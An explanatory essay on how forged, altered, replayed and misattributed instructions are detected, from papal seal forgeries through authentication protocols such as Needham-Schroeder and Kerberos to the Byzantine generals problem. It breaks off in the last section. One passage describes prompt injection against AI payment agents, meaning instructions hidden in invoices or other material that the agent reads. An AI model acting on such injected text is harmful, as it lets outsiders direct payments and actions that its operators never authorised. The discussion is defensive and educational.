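# Forged and reused instructions: how people and automated systems detect false authority

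## What an authoritative instruction is, and four ways to counterfeit one

An authoritative instruction is a message that changes what other people or systems may or must do because of who issued it. Court orders, bank transfer orders and a manager's approval of a purchase are examples. People have forged such messages for as long as institutions have relied on them, by inventing orders, changing the wording of real ones, reusing old permissions, or signing with somebody else's name. People first detected forgeries by inspecting seals, parchment and handwriting. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have added cryptographic methods for messages between machines. More recently, the recipient of an instruction may be an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, move money or change files.

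Suppose a city's treasurer instructs a payment agent to pay a supplier 40,000 euros. If a stranger types the same sentence, the agent should do nothing. The instruction's authority must therefore come from something about the speaker and the setting, since the wording is identical.

### Why some sentences change what others may do

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "performative" for an utterance that performs an action rather than describing one, such as saying "I do" to marry someone at a wedding. A performative is neither true nor false, but it can fail, and Austin set out six conditions for success. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. If it presupposes certain thoughts or intentions, they must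 have them and must act accordingly afterwards.

A breach of any of the first four conditions produces a "misfire", and the act is void. If the purser conducts the ship's wedding instead of the captain, the couple is not married. If a man whom nobody chose for the job smashes the bottle on a new ship and announces a name, the ship does not get that name. Insincerity does not void the act. Someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised, though in bad faith. Likewise, if a city's rules reserve payment decisions to the treasurer, a corrupt payment order from the treasurer is still an order, but a well-meant one from a clerk is not.

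John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, found no consistent principle in Austin's classification of speech acts and proposed another, based on the point of each act. One of his classes is the declaration, where "saying makes it so", as in "You're fired" or "I appoint you chairman". Performing one requires not only knowledge of the language but also an institution outside language, such as a church, a state or the law of property, in which the speaker and hearer hold particular places. Judges and umpires are a special case, because they make factual claims that also take effect as declarations. If the umpire calls a runner out and the call survives appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever happened at the base. Searle later argued that money, private property and government depend on language in this way, whereas a tribe could have a language without having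 any of them.

Searle classed orders and permissions as directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something, rather than as declarations. He noticed that permission fits badly there, since it removes a restriction instead of urging anyone to act. For payments and approvals, it is more useful to define a declaration more widely, as a statement that changes what people or systems may or must do because its maker has the power to make it. The treasurer's order is a declaration in this sense because it authorizes the agent to pay the supplier, which the agent was not authorized to do before.

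Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot put the idea into logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). Their basic relation is "counts as". Within an institution s, a fact A may count as another fact B, which they write A ⇒ₛ B, and if A then occurs, B is officially the case in s. Researchers who built on this work spell out a power as follows:

(conditions hold ∧ person i performs the procedure) ⇒ₛ result

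In the city, the condition is that i is the treasurer, the procedure is to enter an order in the payment system, and the result is an authorised payment. Jones and Sergot distinguished this kind of power from permission and from practical ability. A clerk who knows the treasurer's password has the practical ability to release money but no power to authorise it. A treasurer whom the council has told to hold all payments until an audit may still have the power to authorise them, but not the permission. An order the treasurer enters would then be valid, but the treasurer would be answerable for it.

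The distinction matters more once the participants are programs. Artikis and Sergot studied "open" systems of software agents, in which parties with competing interests build the agents and cannot inspect one another's. Because agents may break the system's rules by accident or on purpose, its designers have to write down what each agent is permitted, obliged and empowered to do.

### The four faults in one payment

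In the genuine instruction, the treasurer orders one payment of 40,000 euros to the account printed on the supplier's invoice. Someone could counterfeit this instruction in four ways.

An instruction is *fabricated* if nobody involved in the matter ever issued it. An outsider makes up the order and sends it to the agent.

The order is *altered* if the treasurer issued it and somebody changed it afterwards. The obvious target is the account number. The amount, the supplier's name and the invoice reference stay correct, so a person who skims the order probably won't notice the change.

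A genuine instruction is *replayed* if someone sends it again, to the same agent or a different one. The agent pays on Monday, receives an exact copy of the instruction on Thursday and pays again. The city loses 80,000 euros, although the treasurer wrote every word of both messages. Someone could also send the copy to another agent that accepts the treasurer's orders, such as one at the municipal water company.

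An instruction is *misattributed* if the message credits it to the wrong maker. Suppose a clerk thinks a supplier has waited long enough, writes the payment order and puts the treasurer's name under it. The clerk has made a real decision, and it may be a sensible one. But like Austin's purser, the clerk lacks the authority to act and is posing as someone who has it.

These categories can overlap, as Austin admitted his own kinds of failure do. An altered order, for example, could be described as a fabrication assembled from genuine parts. The division is still useful because the evidence differs. Comparing an altered order with its original reveals the change, while a replayed order matches its original exactly.

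### A genuine seal on a false letter

Clerks of the medieval papacy had to deal with several of these faults at once. Papal letters conferred offices, incomes and jurisdiction, so a convincing forgery was worth money. Each letter was authenticated by a lead seal, which hung from a string threaded through the parchment. In 1198 a clerk in Milan presented the cathedral chapter with a papal mandate ordering it to admit him as a canon. The chapter had doubts and sent the document to Pope Innocent III. He found the style and handwriting slightly odd but the seal authentic, which astonished him because he knew he had never sent the letter. Looking more closely, he saw that the lead bulged a little at the top. When he pulled the string there, it slid out without resistance, and he could see that its end had been cut. Somebody had cut the seal from a real letter, heated the lead and inserted the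 string of the forged one.

Innocent answered the chapter with a catalogue of methods. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Forgery, Forger* counts nine of them, and the number is right for the text in the later collection of church law under Gregory IX. The copy in Innocent's own register lacks two. In full the list runs:

1. The forger attaches a false seal.
2. He draws the whole string out of a genuine seal and uses a new string to fix the seal to a false letter.
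3. He cuts the string under the fold of the parchment, where the cut does not show, and mends it with similar hemp after moving the seal.
4. He cuts the string at the upper edge of the seal, passes it through a false letter and pushes it back into the lead, as in the Milan case.
5. He changes a few words of a genuine letter by light erasure.
6. He washes off the whole text, whitens the parchment and writes a new one (absent from the register).
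7. He glues a thin sheet with a new text over the old one (absent from the register).
8. Someone knowingly accepts a papal letter from hands other than those of the pope or his sealing officer.
9. Someone slips a false letter into the pile that awaits sealing, and the officer seals it with the rest.

In at least seven of the nine forgeries on the list, the seal is real. A recipient who examined only the seal would have accepted all of these, because the seal proved only that the papal office had once sealed something. Only the string connected the seal to the text. The list does not include a genuine letter used twice.

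To detect forgeries, Innocent told recipients to compare seals with a known specimen and to check the strings and the level of the lead. He also pointed out to one archbishop that the pope always addressed a bishop as "venerable brother", so a letter calling him "beloved son" should have made him suspicious. Church lawyers later added a rule, described in the Catholic Encyclopedia, that a judge who finds a document merely doubtful should inquire at the Roman office that supposedly issued it.

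Strictness could also go too far. Innocent dismissed some accusations of forgery as frivolous, including a complaint that the capital S in the greeting had too long a stroke. The tests also required genuine documents for comparison. Innocent accepted two spurious privileges in the name of Pope Constantine, supposedly five hundred years old, because his chancery had no material by which to judge a document of that age.

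### Five questions for the recipient

Anyone who is about to act on a declaration, whether a cathedral chapter or a payment system, has five things to settle.

| | What the recipient asks about the payment order | Fault that the answer can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who made it? | Fabricated, misattributed |
| Integrity | Is this the text its maker issued, account number included? | Altered |
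| Freshness | Did the maker issue it for this payment, or is it left over from an earlier one? | Replayed later |
| Context | Did the maker mean it for this agent and this invoice? | Replayed elsewhere |
| Standing | Does the maker hold the power to order this payment now? | Misattributed, once the true maker is known |

Resolving misattribution takes two questions. Asking about origin reveals that the clerk wrote the order, and asking about standing reveals that a clerk has no authority to write it. The question of standing also catches a problem outside the four faults. Suppose the treasurer signs an order on Friday, the council dismisses the treasurer on Saturday and the agent reads the order on Monday. The order is authentic, unchanged, unused and meant for this agent, but its maker no longer holds the office.

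None of the five questions reveals whether somebody deceived the maker. Suppose a fraudster writes to the treasurer in the supplier's name and reports a change of bank account. The treasurer believes it and issues an order with the new number. The order's origin, integrity, freshness, context and standing are all in order, but the money goes to the fraudster. The ninth method on Innocent's list worked the same way, since a real officer applied a real seal to a letter he had never meant to approve. Austin distinguished such cases from his misfires. He wrote that acts done under duress or by mistake may also turn out void or voidable, but that this is a weakness of actions in general. To the recipient, an order from a deceived treasurer looks exactly like an order from a well-informed one. Evidence of the deception has to come from outside the message, for instance from a telephone call to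 the supplier at a number the city already had.

### When the recipient is an agent

A payment agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The *context* is all the text the model works from at a given step: the operator's standing instructions, the treasurer's message, the supplier's invoice and the results of earlier steps. A *tool call* is output from the model in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment function followed by an account number and an amount. Ordinary software, rather than the model itself, carries out the call and adds the result to the context for the model's next step.

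This arrangement makes it hard for the model to tell where an instruction came from, because the treasurer's order and the small print of an invoice both reach it as text in one context. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent reads. A model that goes by the words alone can judge their style, roughly as the Milan chapter could have done with a letter that had no seal. The surrounding software is better placed to run a cryptographic check, either before a message enters the context or before a tool call takes effect.

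Researchers also disagree about whether a model's output can be a declaration in its own right. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, treat language models' outputs as speech acts. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, are more cautious about assertion. They take seriously the objections that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and any stake in their own credibility, and they settle on the term "proto-assertion" for what current systems produce. They also consider whether a machine speaks as a proxy. In an example they take from Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she voices is his. Williams and Bayne find this account unsatisfactory for chatbots, partly because proxy speech normally has a clear principal.

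A payment agent has a plausible principal in the city that put it to work. On Searle's account, most declarations, unlike assertions, have no sincerity condition, so whether the machine believes anything seems to matter less. It matters more whether the city's rules give a tool call any effect, and on whose authority.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography can establish an order's origin and integrity far more firmly than lead and string. The simplest tool is the *hash function*, which turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The same message always yields the same digest. If one figure of the account number changes, the digest changes completely, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest. An agent's software can therefore check whether the order it received is the original,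 provided it obtains the right digest by a trustworthy route. A digest sent with the order doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can change the account number and compute a new digest.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) relies on a secret key, k, shared by the treasurer's software and the agent's software. For an order m, the treasurer's software computes a tag, t = MAC(k, m), and sends m and t. The agent's software repeats the calculation, and a match means that somebody with the key produced the tag for exactly this text. But because both sides hold k, an auditor in a later dispute cannot tell from the tag whether the treasurer made the order or the agent's software fabricated it.

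A *digital signature* removes that ambiguity by using two keys. The treasurer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on m, but anyone with the public key, including an auditor or a court, can check it. The trick with the papal seal no longer works because the signature depends on the text, so a signature copied from one order fails the check on another.

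A digital signature protects only what the signer included. If the treasurer's software signs the amount and the supplier's name but leaves out the account number, a thief can change the number and the signature remains valid. Cryptographers call the tie between a permission and the action, recipient and context it covers *binding*. In this example, the binding doesn't cover the recipient's account. A signature also identifies a key, and only indirectly a person, so a clerk who borrows the treasurer's smart card and knows the PIN can produce a valid one.

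A replayed order also passes the signature check, because the copy that arrives on Thursday has the same text and signature as Monday's order. To detect the repetition, the agent's software needs either a record of what it has already paid or something unique in each order, such as a nonce (a value used only once).

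## Nonces, timestamps and sequence numbers, 1978 to 1996

Banks had to recognise repeated payment orders long before computers could sign them. In the nineteenth century they began to send payment instructions by telegraph. Operators relayed each telegram from office to office, and a dishonest operator could change it or send it twice, so banks added a secret "test word" that changed over time. Bellovin, in *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era*, dates the practice in telegraphy to the 1870s and lists bank employees and poorly paid operators among the threats.

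Banks also calculated a number, called the test key, from the payment details. Anderson gives an example in *Cryptography*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. The two banks share a secret table that gives a number for each digit in each position of the amount. For £376,514, the sending clerk finds 53 for no millions, 54 for 300,000, 29 for 70,000 and 71 for 6,000. The clerk ignores the smaller digits and adds the four numbers to get 207. The receiving clerk repeats the calculation. Most real systems also had tables for the currency and the date, and some had tables for the recipient's account number.

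Like a signature, a test key protects only the information used to calculate it. In Anderson's example, an operator could change the amount to £376,999 and the test key would still be 207. An exact copy of the telegram would also pass. If the sum includes the date, a copy of Monday's telegram fails on Thursday, but a copy sent the same day still passes. The banks can catch that copy by also including a number that goes up by one with each message. The receiving bank then only has to remember the last number, and a gap in the numbers reveals a missing telegram.

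Test keys were weak by modern standards. Anderson estimates that a patient analyst could reconstruct enough of the tables from a few dozen to a few hundred messages. Yet banks used them until the 1980s, and in several years as a bank security consultant he heard of only two frauds that exploited them. One failed because the attacker didn't understand bank procedures, and the other was a small theft involving a member of staff. Elderly auditors told him these stories over lunch, so the evidence leaves out any fraud that nobody noticed.

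Running numbers suit two banks that already share a table and a history of messages, but two computers on a large network may never have exchanged messages before.

### Two nonces in five messages

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, described how two strangers on a network can agree on a secret key using a server both trust. They assumed that an attacker could place a computer on every communication path and therefore copy, change, replay or invent any message. They also wanted to avoid relying on a single network clock.

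The two users are Alice and Bob. Alice shares a long-term secret key, KA, with the server, and Bob shares another, KB. The server creates a *session key*, K, for one conversation between them. Alice chooses the nonce NA, and Bob chooses NB. The notation enc(KB; K, Alice) means a text containing K and Alice's name, encrypted with KB.

| | From and to | Contents | What the recipient can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
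| 1 | Alice to server | Alice, Bob, NA | Nothing yet, since anybody could have sent it |
| 2 | Server to Alice | enc(KA; NA, Bob, K, enc(KB; K, Alice)) | The server wrote this after Alice's request, and K is for talking to Bob |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | enc(KB; K, Alice) | The server at some time issued K for Alice and Bob |
| 4 | Bob to Alice | enc(K; NB) | Bob has K |
| 5 | Alice to Bob | enc(K; NB − 1) | Somebody who has K is answering now |

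The first nonce, NA, proves only to Alice that message 2 is new. She has just chosen NA, and only she and the server could have encrypted the reply that contains it. Without NA, an attacker could replay an old message 2 and make her reuse an old key.

Bob's name in message 2 protects Alice against a different attack. Message 1 travels unencrypted, so an attacker can replace Bob's name with his own, and the server will issue a key for Alice and the attacker. If message 2 didn't name the other party, Alice would use that key thinking she was talking to Bob.

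Message 3 contains what later systems call a *ticket*. Alice can't read it, because the server encrypted it with Bob's key, so she passes it on to Bob. Bob then sends the second nonce, NB, to find out whether the person who sent him the ticket has K. The subtraction in message 5 only makes the reply differ from Bob's message, so that nobody can pass the test by sending that message back to him.

Bob never learns when the server issued K. Needham and Schroeder wrote that he would therefore have to remember Alice's earlier keys indefinitely to check that K is new. They introduced the nonce NB so that he would not have to. An attacker who replays an old conversation cannot answer a nonce that Bob has just chosen, unless the attacker has K.

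### An old ticket with a stolen key

What if the attacker does have K? Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered this possibility. An attacker who records a conversation can take as long as he likes to steal or work out its session key, and the protocol has no date after which the key stops working. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He sends Bob the recorded ticket, enc(KB; K, Alice).
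2. Bob decrypts it, finds K and Alice's name, and sends enc(K; NB) to Alice.
3. The attacker intercepts this message, decrypts it with the stolen K and returns enc(K; NB − 1).

All of Bob's checks succeed. The ticket is genuine and unaltered, the server made it for him, and NB is new. But NB shows only that the other party has K now, and Bob wrongly concludes that K is new. From then on he accepts anything encrypted with K as coming from Alice, so the attacker can forge any number of orders in her name after replaying a single ticket.

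The theft of Alice's long-term key, KA, would do even more damage. An attacker with KA could ask the server for session keys to talk to many other people, and could go on using them after Alice discovered the theft and changed KA. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) credits this point to *A key distribution protocol using event markers* (Bauer, Berson and Feiertag, 1983).

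Denning and Sacco's repair puts the time of issue, T, into the ticket. In the Security Protocols Open Repository's version, *Denning-Sacco shared key*, Alice asks the server for a key and receives enc(KA; Bob, K, T, enc(KB; K, Alice, T)). She forwards the inner part, the ticket, to Bob, who checks T against his own clock and rejects the ticket if it is too old. Bob no longer needs to send NB, so the protocol has three messages instead of five.

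If the two clocks can differ by up to e seconds and delivery can take up to d seconds, Bob must accept tickets that look up to e + d seconds old, or he will reject honest users. An attacker who steals K within that time can still use it.

### The price of a shared clock

In the mid-1980s, engineers at MIT's Project Athena built Denning and Sacco's timestamps into Kerberos, a system for logging in to network services. Denning and Sacco had argued that clocks accurate to the minute would be good enough, but had not discussed how to protect the clocks. Davis and Geer (1995) describe the resulting weakness in *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift*. If an attacker can set Bob's clock back to last March, a ticket from last March looks new.

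Kerberos let clocks differ by up to five minutes, so a timestamp alone would have given an attacker five minutes to replay a login message. To prevent this, its designers had each server keep the timestamps it received in a "replay cache" for five minutes and reject repeats. Burrows and colleagues remarked that implementations did not always include this check.

Restarting a computer after a power cut posed a more awkward problem. Its clock might be wrong, but it needed the right time to judge whether any message was fresh, including a message about the time. Davis and Geer credit Bellovin and Merritt, then at AT&T Bell Labs, with pointing this out in 1990. An attacker could replay a whole day's network traffic to the restarted machine and make it accept an old, stolen session key. The only defence was for the machine to send a nonce and wait for a reply containing it, the kind of exchange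 that timestamps had replaced.

Davis and Geer therefore proposed using a nonce once, at login or startup, and timestamps afterwards. The server's first reply contains both proof that it is fresh and the time on the server's clock. If Alice's clock shows 14:00 when the time in the ticket is 14:07, her software adds seven minutes to her clock's readings for the rest of the session. Her clock can then be wrong, as long as it runs at a steady rate.

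They also considered the practical obstacles to synchronised clocks serious. Rival departments in a company resisted central control of their machines, and internet providers could hardly impose a clock on customers at home. Someone who carried a laptop between organisations would have had its clock reset at each one.

Other researchers, including Bauer and colleagues, repaired the 1978 protocol without requiring the parties to keep absolute time. Needham and Schroeder published their own repair in *Authentication Revisited* (1987). In this version, Bob chooses a nonce before Alice contacts the server, and the server puts it in the ticket. When the ticket arrives, Bob can tell that the server made it after he chose the nonce. This takes extra messages, and the nonce doesn't prove that the ticket is fresh if Alice uses it again. In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (1993), Neuman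 and Stubblebine argued that protocols need timestamps to let users authenticate themselves repeatedly without a new request each time. By then most authentication services in production used timestamps.

### Who said it recently, and who may say it

In the late 1980s Needham returned to his own protocol with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi. They wanted a way to write down exactly what each party could conclude from each message and what it had to assume beforehand. In their logic, "P believes X" means that P is entitled to act as though X were true. Their first rule deals with a message's origin. If P believes that only P and Q have a certain key, and P receives X encrypted with it, then P believes that Q *once said* X, which could have been a minute ago or last year.

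Two further rules turn this into something P can act on. The first is *nonce verification*:

P believes fresh(X), and P believes (Q once said X) ⟹ P believes (Q believes X)

Here fresh(X) means that nobody sent X in any message before the present run of the protocol. If Q said X only recently, P may assume that Q still holds to it. The second is the *jurisdiction* rule:

P believes (Q has jurisdiction over X), and P believes (Q believes X) ⟹ P believes X

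Q has jurisdiction over X if Q is an authority on X and P should trust Q about it. For example, the server has jurisdiction over which session keys are good.

Applying the rules to Bob's ticket reveals the flaw that Denning and Sacco had found. From enc(KB; K, Alice), Bob can conclude that the server once said "K is a good key for Alice and Bob". He trusts the server about keys, as the jurisdiction rule requires. But he must apply the nonce-verification rule first, and he doesn't know that any part of the ticket is fresh. To complete the proof, Burrows and colleagues had to assume that Bob regards any such key as fresh. Needham and Schroeder had made this assumption without realising it. In Kerberos, Bob trusts the clocks, so he believes that the timestamp T is fresh. By a further rule, he can treat the whole ticket as fresh if one part of it is, which completes the proof.

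The two rules separate questions that a recipient can easily confuse. If the clerk from the treasurer example sends a payment order this morning under his own name, nonce verification establishes that he wants the payment now, but the jurisdiction rule does not apply because he has no authority over payments. A copy of the treasurer's order from last year fails nonce verification instead, since she had the authority but nothing proves that she still wants the payment.

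Messages can establish freshness with a nonce or a timestamp, but Burrows and colleagues wrote down jurisdiction as an assumption before the first message in the protocols they examined. Their logic also treats present beliefs as stable until the protocol run ends. This is reasonable for an exchange that takes a second, but it means the logic can't detect that somebody has lost office while an order waits in a queue.

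Burrows and colleagues used the method to find errors that the designers had missed. In an early version of the Andrew system's protocol for calling programs on other machines, two parties who already shared a key exchanged nonces, and one then sent the other a new session key. That last message contained nothing that its recipient knew to be fresh, so an attacker could replace it with the same message from an earlier run and get the recipient to adopt an old, possibly stolen key. Burrows and colleagues fixed the protocol by adding the recipient's nonce to the message.

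### Fresh nonces in the wrong conversation

Needham and Schroeder had also proposed a version of their protocol for public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message to Bob with his public key but only Bob can decrypt it. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from the server. The other three are:

1. Alice sends Bob enc(PB; NA, Alice), where PB is his public key.
2. Bob sends Alice enc(PA; NA, NB), where PA is hers.
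3. Alice sends Bob enc(PB; NB).

Only Bob can read NA in the first message, so when NA comes back, Alice concludes that Bob sent the reply. Bob reasons about NB in the same way. Burrows and colleagues also analysed this version. They pointed out that it did not protect against old public keys, but they otherwise derived the result the designers wanted, which was that Alice and Bob each believe they share the two nonces only with each other.

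In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack that needs no stolen key and no old message. Suppose Alice opens a conversation with Mallory, a dishonest trader who has a properly registered public key, PM, and wants to pose as Alice to Bob.

1. Alice sends Mallory enc(PM; NA, Alice), as the protocol requires.
2. Mallory decrypts it and sends Bob enc(PB; NA, Alice).
3. Bob replies with enc(PA; NA, NB). Mallory intercepts the reply but can't read it, so he passes it to Alice unchanged.
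4. Alice finds her nonce in it, assumes that it comes from Mallory and sends him enc(PM; NB).
5. Mallory now has NB and sends Bob enc(PB; NB).

Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice, although she has never contacted him. The damage continues after the exchange because the two nonces were meant to serve as shared secrets. Burrows and colleagues describe how Bob may take a later message as Alice's if it contains NA and is encrypted with his public key. If Bob runs a bank, Mallory can now order a payment from Alice's account, and Bob will attribute the order to Alice even though every nonce in the exchange is new.

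The logic missed this because Burrows and colleagues had stated that they would study only trustworthy participants, and Mallory is a participant who cheats. Their conclusion holds when Alice starts a conversation with Bob and everyone follows the rules. But the protocol's users needed a guarantee against somebody like Mallory. From the mid-1990s researchers turned increasingly to model checkers, programs that search through an attacker's possible moves in a small version of a protocol. In 1996 Lowe applied one to this protocol.

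In Lowe's repair, Bob includes his own name in his reply, which becomes enc(PA; NA, NB, Bob). When Mallory passes it on, Alice expects a message from Mallory, finds Bob's name and stops. Mallory can't remove the name because he can't decrypt the reply.

A nonce connects a reply to a question, but it doesn't identify the reply's sender or intended recipient. Those names have to be inside the protected part of the message. Needham and Schroeder had explained this for the shared-key version, where the server's reply to Alice contains Bob's name, but in the same paper they left Bob's name out of his own reply. Nobody published the consequence for 17 years. They had warned that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal.

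A signature doesn't always identify the source of a message either. In a draft of the X.509 standard for signed communication, Alice encrypted confidential data for Bob and then signed the result. Burrows and colleagues noticed that Mallory could intercept the message, remove her signature and add his own. Bob would then attribute the data to Mallory, who couldn't read it. Their simplest remedy was for Alice to sign the data before encrypting it.

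### What the recipient has to remember

By the mid-1990s, designers had four basic ways to detect a repeated message. The sender could add a random nonce, a timestamp or a counter, or the recipient could choose the nonce and require the sender to return it encrypted or signed, as Bob does with NB. This last method is called *challenge–response*. The methods differ in the *state* they need, the information a recipient has to keep between messages.

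| Method | State the recipient needs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random nonce from the sender | Every nonce received under the current key | Any copy that arrives after the recipient has deleted the nonce |
| Timestamp | A clock close to the sender's | Any number of copies until the timestamp is too old |
| Counter with a sliding window | For each sender, the highest number so far and a mark for each recent number | A delayed original that is still inside the window, and old copies if the recipient loses the count |
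| Challenge–response | Its own unanswered challenge | An answer that somebody obtains live from another conversation, as in Lowe's attack |

A random nonce from Alice is of no use to Bob unless he keeps a record of the nonces he has received, because he cannot otherwise tell whether it has appeared before. Alice needs no long record to use NA, her challenge to the server, because she chose it herself and waits for the reply.

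Counters need much less storage. The simplest rule is to accept a message only if its number is higher than any received before. Burrows's Wide-mouthed-frog protocol applies this rule to timestamps from the server, and Bob accepts one only if it is later than any other he has received from the server. But the internet often delivers packets out of order, and the simple rule would reject every genuine packet that arrived after a higher-numbered one.

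A *sliding window* allows for this, and IPsec, a set of standards for protecting internet traffic, uses one. Suppose the window covers 64 numbers and the highest so far is 1,000. The recipient keeps one bit for each number from 937 to 1,000 to record whether that packet has arrived. If packet 970 arrives late, the recipient accepts it the first time and rejects any copy. It rejects packet 936 even if that packet is genuine and new, because it no longer has a record that far back. When packet 1,003 arrives and passes its authentication check, the window moves up to cover 940 to 1,003. The check has to come first, or an attacker could send a forged packet with a huge number and move the window past all the genuine ones.

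This takes 64 bits and one number for each sender, however many packets arrive. But a counter doesn't show when a packet was sent. If an attacker intercepts packet 1,004 and the sender sends nothing more, the attacker can deliver it the next day and the recipient will accept it. For a payment order, that delay could do as much harm as a duplicate.

Challenge–response handles delay better, since the recipient can refuse an answer that takes too long. The recipient must not repeat a challenge, and Davis and Geer add that outsiders must not be able to influence which challenge the recipient chooses. An attacker who can get the recipient to reissue an old challenge can reuse the recorded answer. They also note that challenge–response always takes at least one more message than a timestamp for the same protection. It doesn't work for a letter or a queued order whose sender has gone offline.

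### How long to keep a nonce

Needham and Schroeder avoided timestamps elsewhere but used them for electronic mail, together with a register of received messages. Each message contains its sending time, precise enough that no two messages from one source have the same timestamp. The recipient records each message's source and timestamp in the register and chooses an interval T long enough to cover clock differences and delivery time. The recipient rejects a message if it is already in the register or if its timestamp is more than T old.

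The register no longer has to grow forever, because the recipient can delete entries older than T and the timestamp check will still reject later copies of those messages. The clocks don't have to agree closely, as long as T allows for the difference between them.

The same rule works with a random nonce as the identifier. If a service receives 10,000 messages a second and keeps each nonce for 60 seconds, it holds

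10,000 × 60 = 600,000 nonces

at any time. At 16 bytes each, they take up 9.6 megabytes, plus whatever the software needs to search them quickly. Shorter nonces would save little and cause trouble. Among 600,000 random nonces of 4 bytes, about 42 pairs would match by chance, and the service would reject genuine messages as copies. With 16 bytes, the chance of even one match is negligible.

The service must keep a nonce until its own clock would rule out the message that contained it. If it deletes the nonce earlier, a copy can arrive with an acceptable timestamp and no entry in the register. Clock error makes this gap easy to overlook. Suppose messages are valid for 60 seconds and the service tolerates clocks that are up to 5 seconds fast or slow. A sender whose clock is 5 seconds fast sends an order at 12:00:00 and stamps it 12:00:05. The service will accept that timestamp until 12:01:10,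 which is 65 seconds after the stamped time (60 for validity and 5 for tolerance). If it deletes the nonce 60 seconds after arrival, at 12:01:00, an attacker can replay the order for the next ten seconds.

In general, for a message stamped at time t, valid for L seconds, with a permitted clock error of E seconds, the service must keep the nonce until t + L + E on its own clock, which can be up to L + 2E seconds after arrival. In the example, this is 70 seconds, or up to 700,000 nonces and 11.2 megabytes. The five-minute replay cache in Kerberos raises the same issue. If a server accepts timestamps up to five minutes ahead of or behind its own clock, a message from a fast clock can remain acceptable for ten minutes after it arrives. Needham and Schroeder's rule avoids the mistake because it uses the message's own timestamp to decide both when to reject the message and when to delete its entry.

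Slow delivery can make the interval much longer. A person who collects mail once a week needs a T of more than a week, or the check will reject genuine letters, so Needham and Schroeder allowed T to vary with the recipient's activity.

The register also has to survive a restart. If a server keeps it only in memory and crashes, an attacker can replay any message from the last T seconds. The server can store the register on disk, or it can refuse all messages stamped earlier than the restart time plus an allowance for fast clocks and ask senders to try again. Two servers that accept the same orders have a similar problem even without a crash. If each keeps its own register, an attacker can send the original to one and a copy to the other, and both will accept the nonce as new. The servers must share a register, or the sender must name the intended server in the protected part of the order.

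## Orders passed on by relays and deputies, 1982 to 2014

Many orders reach their recipient through somebody else. Suppose a clerk tells the payment office that the treasurer wants a supplier paid. With a signature and a nonce, the office can establish that the clerk just sent this message, but not whether the treasurer ordered the payment. If the office takes the clerk's word, it may wrongly attribute the order to the treasurer.

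### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this difficulty into a puzzle about an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they received. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may send any message they like. A solution has to meet two conditions:

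1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The generals stand for computer components, and a traitor is a broken component that gives different readings to different processors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that three processors are not enough to tolerate a fault in one of them, though engineers had generally assumed they were.

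In the basic version of the puzzle the messages are "oral". They arrive intact and the recipient knows who sent them, but a sender can misreport what somebody else told him. Take a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three being a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from Lieutenant 2. Two situations fit these messages:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
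- The commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander is loyal or the traitor, so he must do the same thing in both cases. Condition 2 requires him to obey a loyal commander's order to attack, so he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat when the commander tells him to retreat and Lieutenant 1 says he was told to attack. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants obey different orders, which breaks condition 1.

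Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version.

With oral messages, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and it follows that six cannot cope with two. If six could, then three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument works for any m.

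With one commander and three lieutenants, the loyal generals can agree on an order even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander sent him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each still hear two orders to attack and one to retreat, so they attack. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", all three lieutenants hear the same three orders and attack. Lieutenant 1 acts correctly in both cases, but he doesn't know whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 lied.

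The number of messages rises quickly with the number of traitors, because the lieutenants must also report what others reported to them. With two traitors among seven generals, the procedure takes 156 messages to deliver one order.

### Two signed orders convict the commander

Digital signatures change the result. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and that anybody can check it. Lieutenant 2 then cannot invent a retreat order from a loyal commander, because he would have to show the commander's signature on it.

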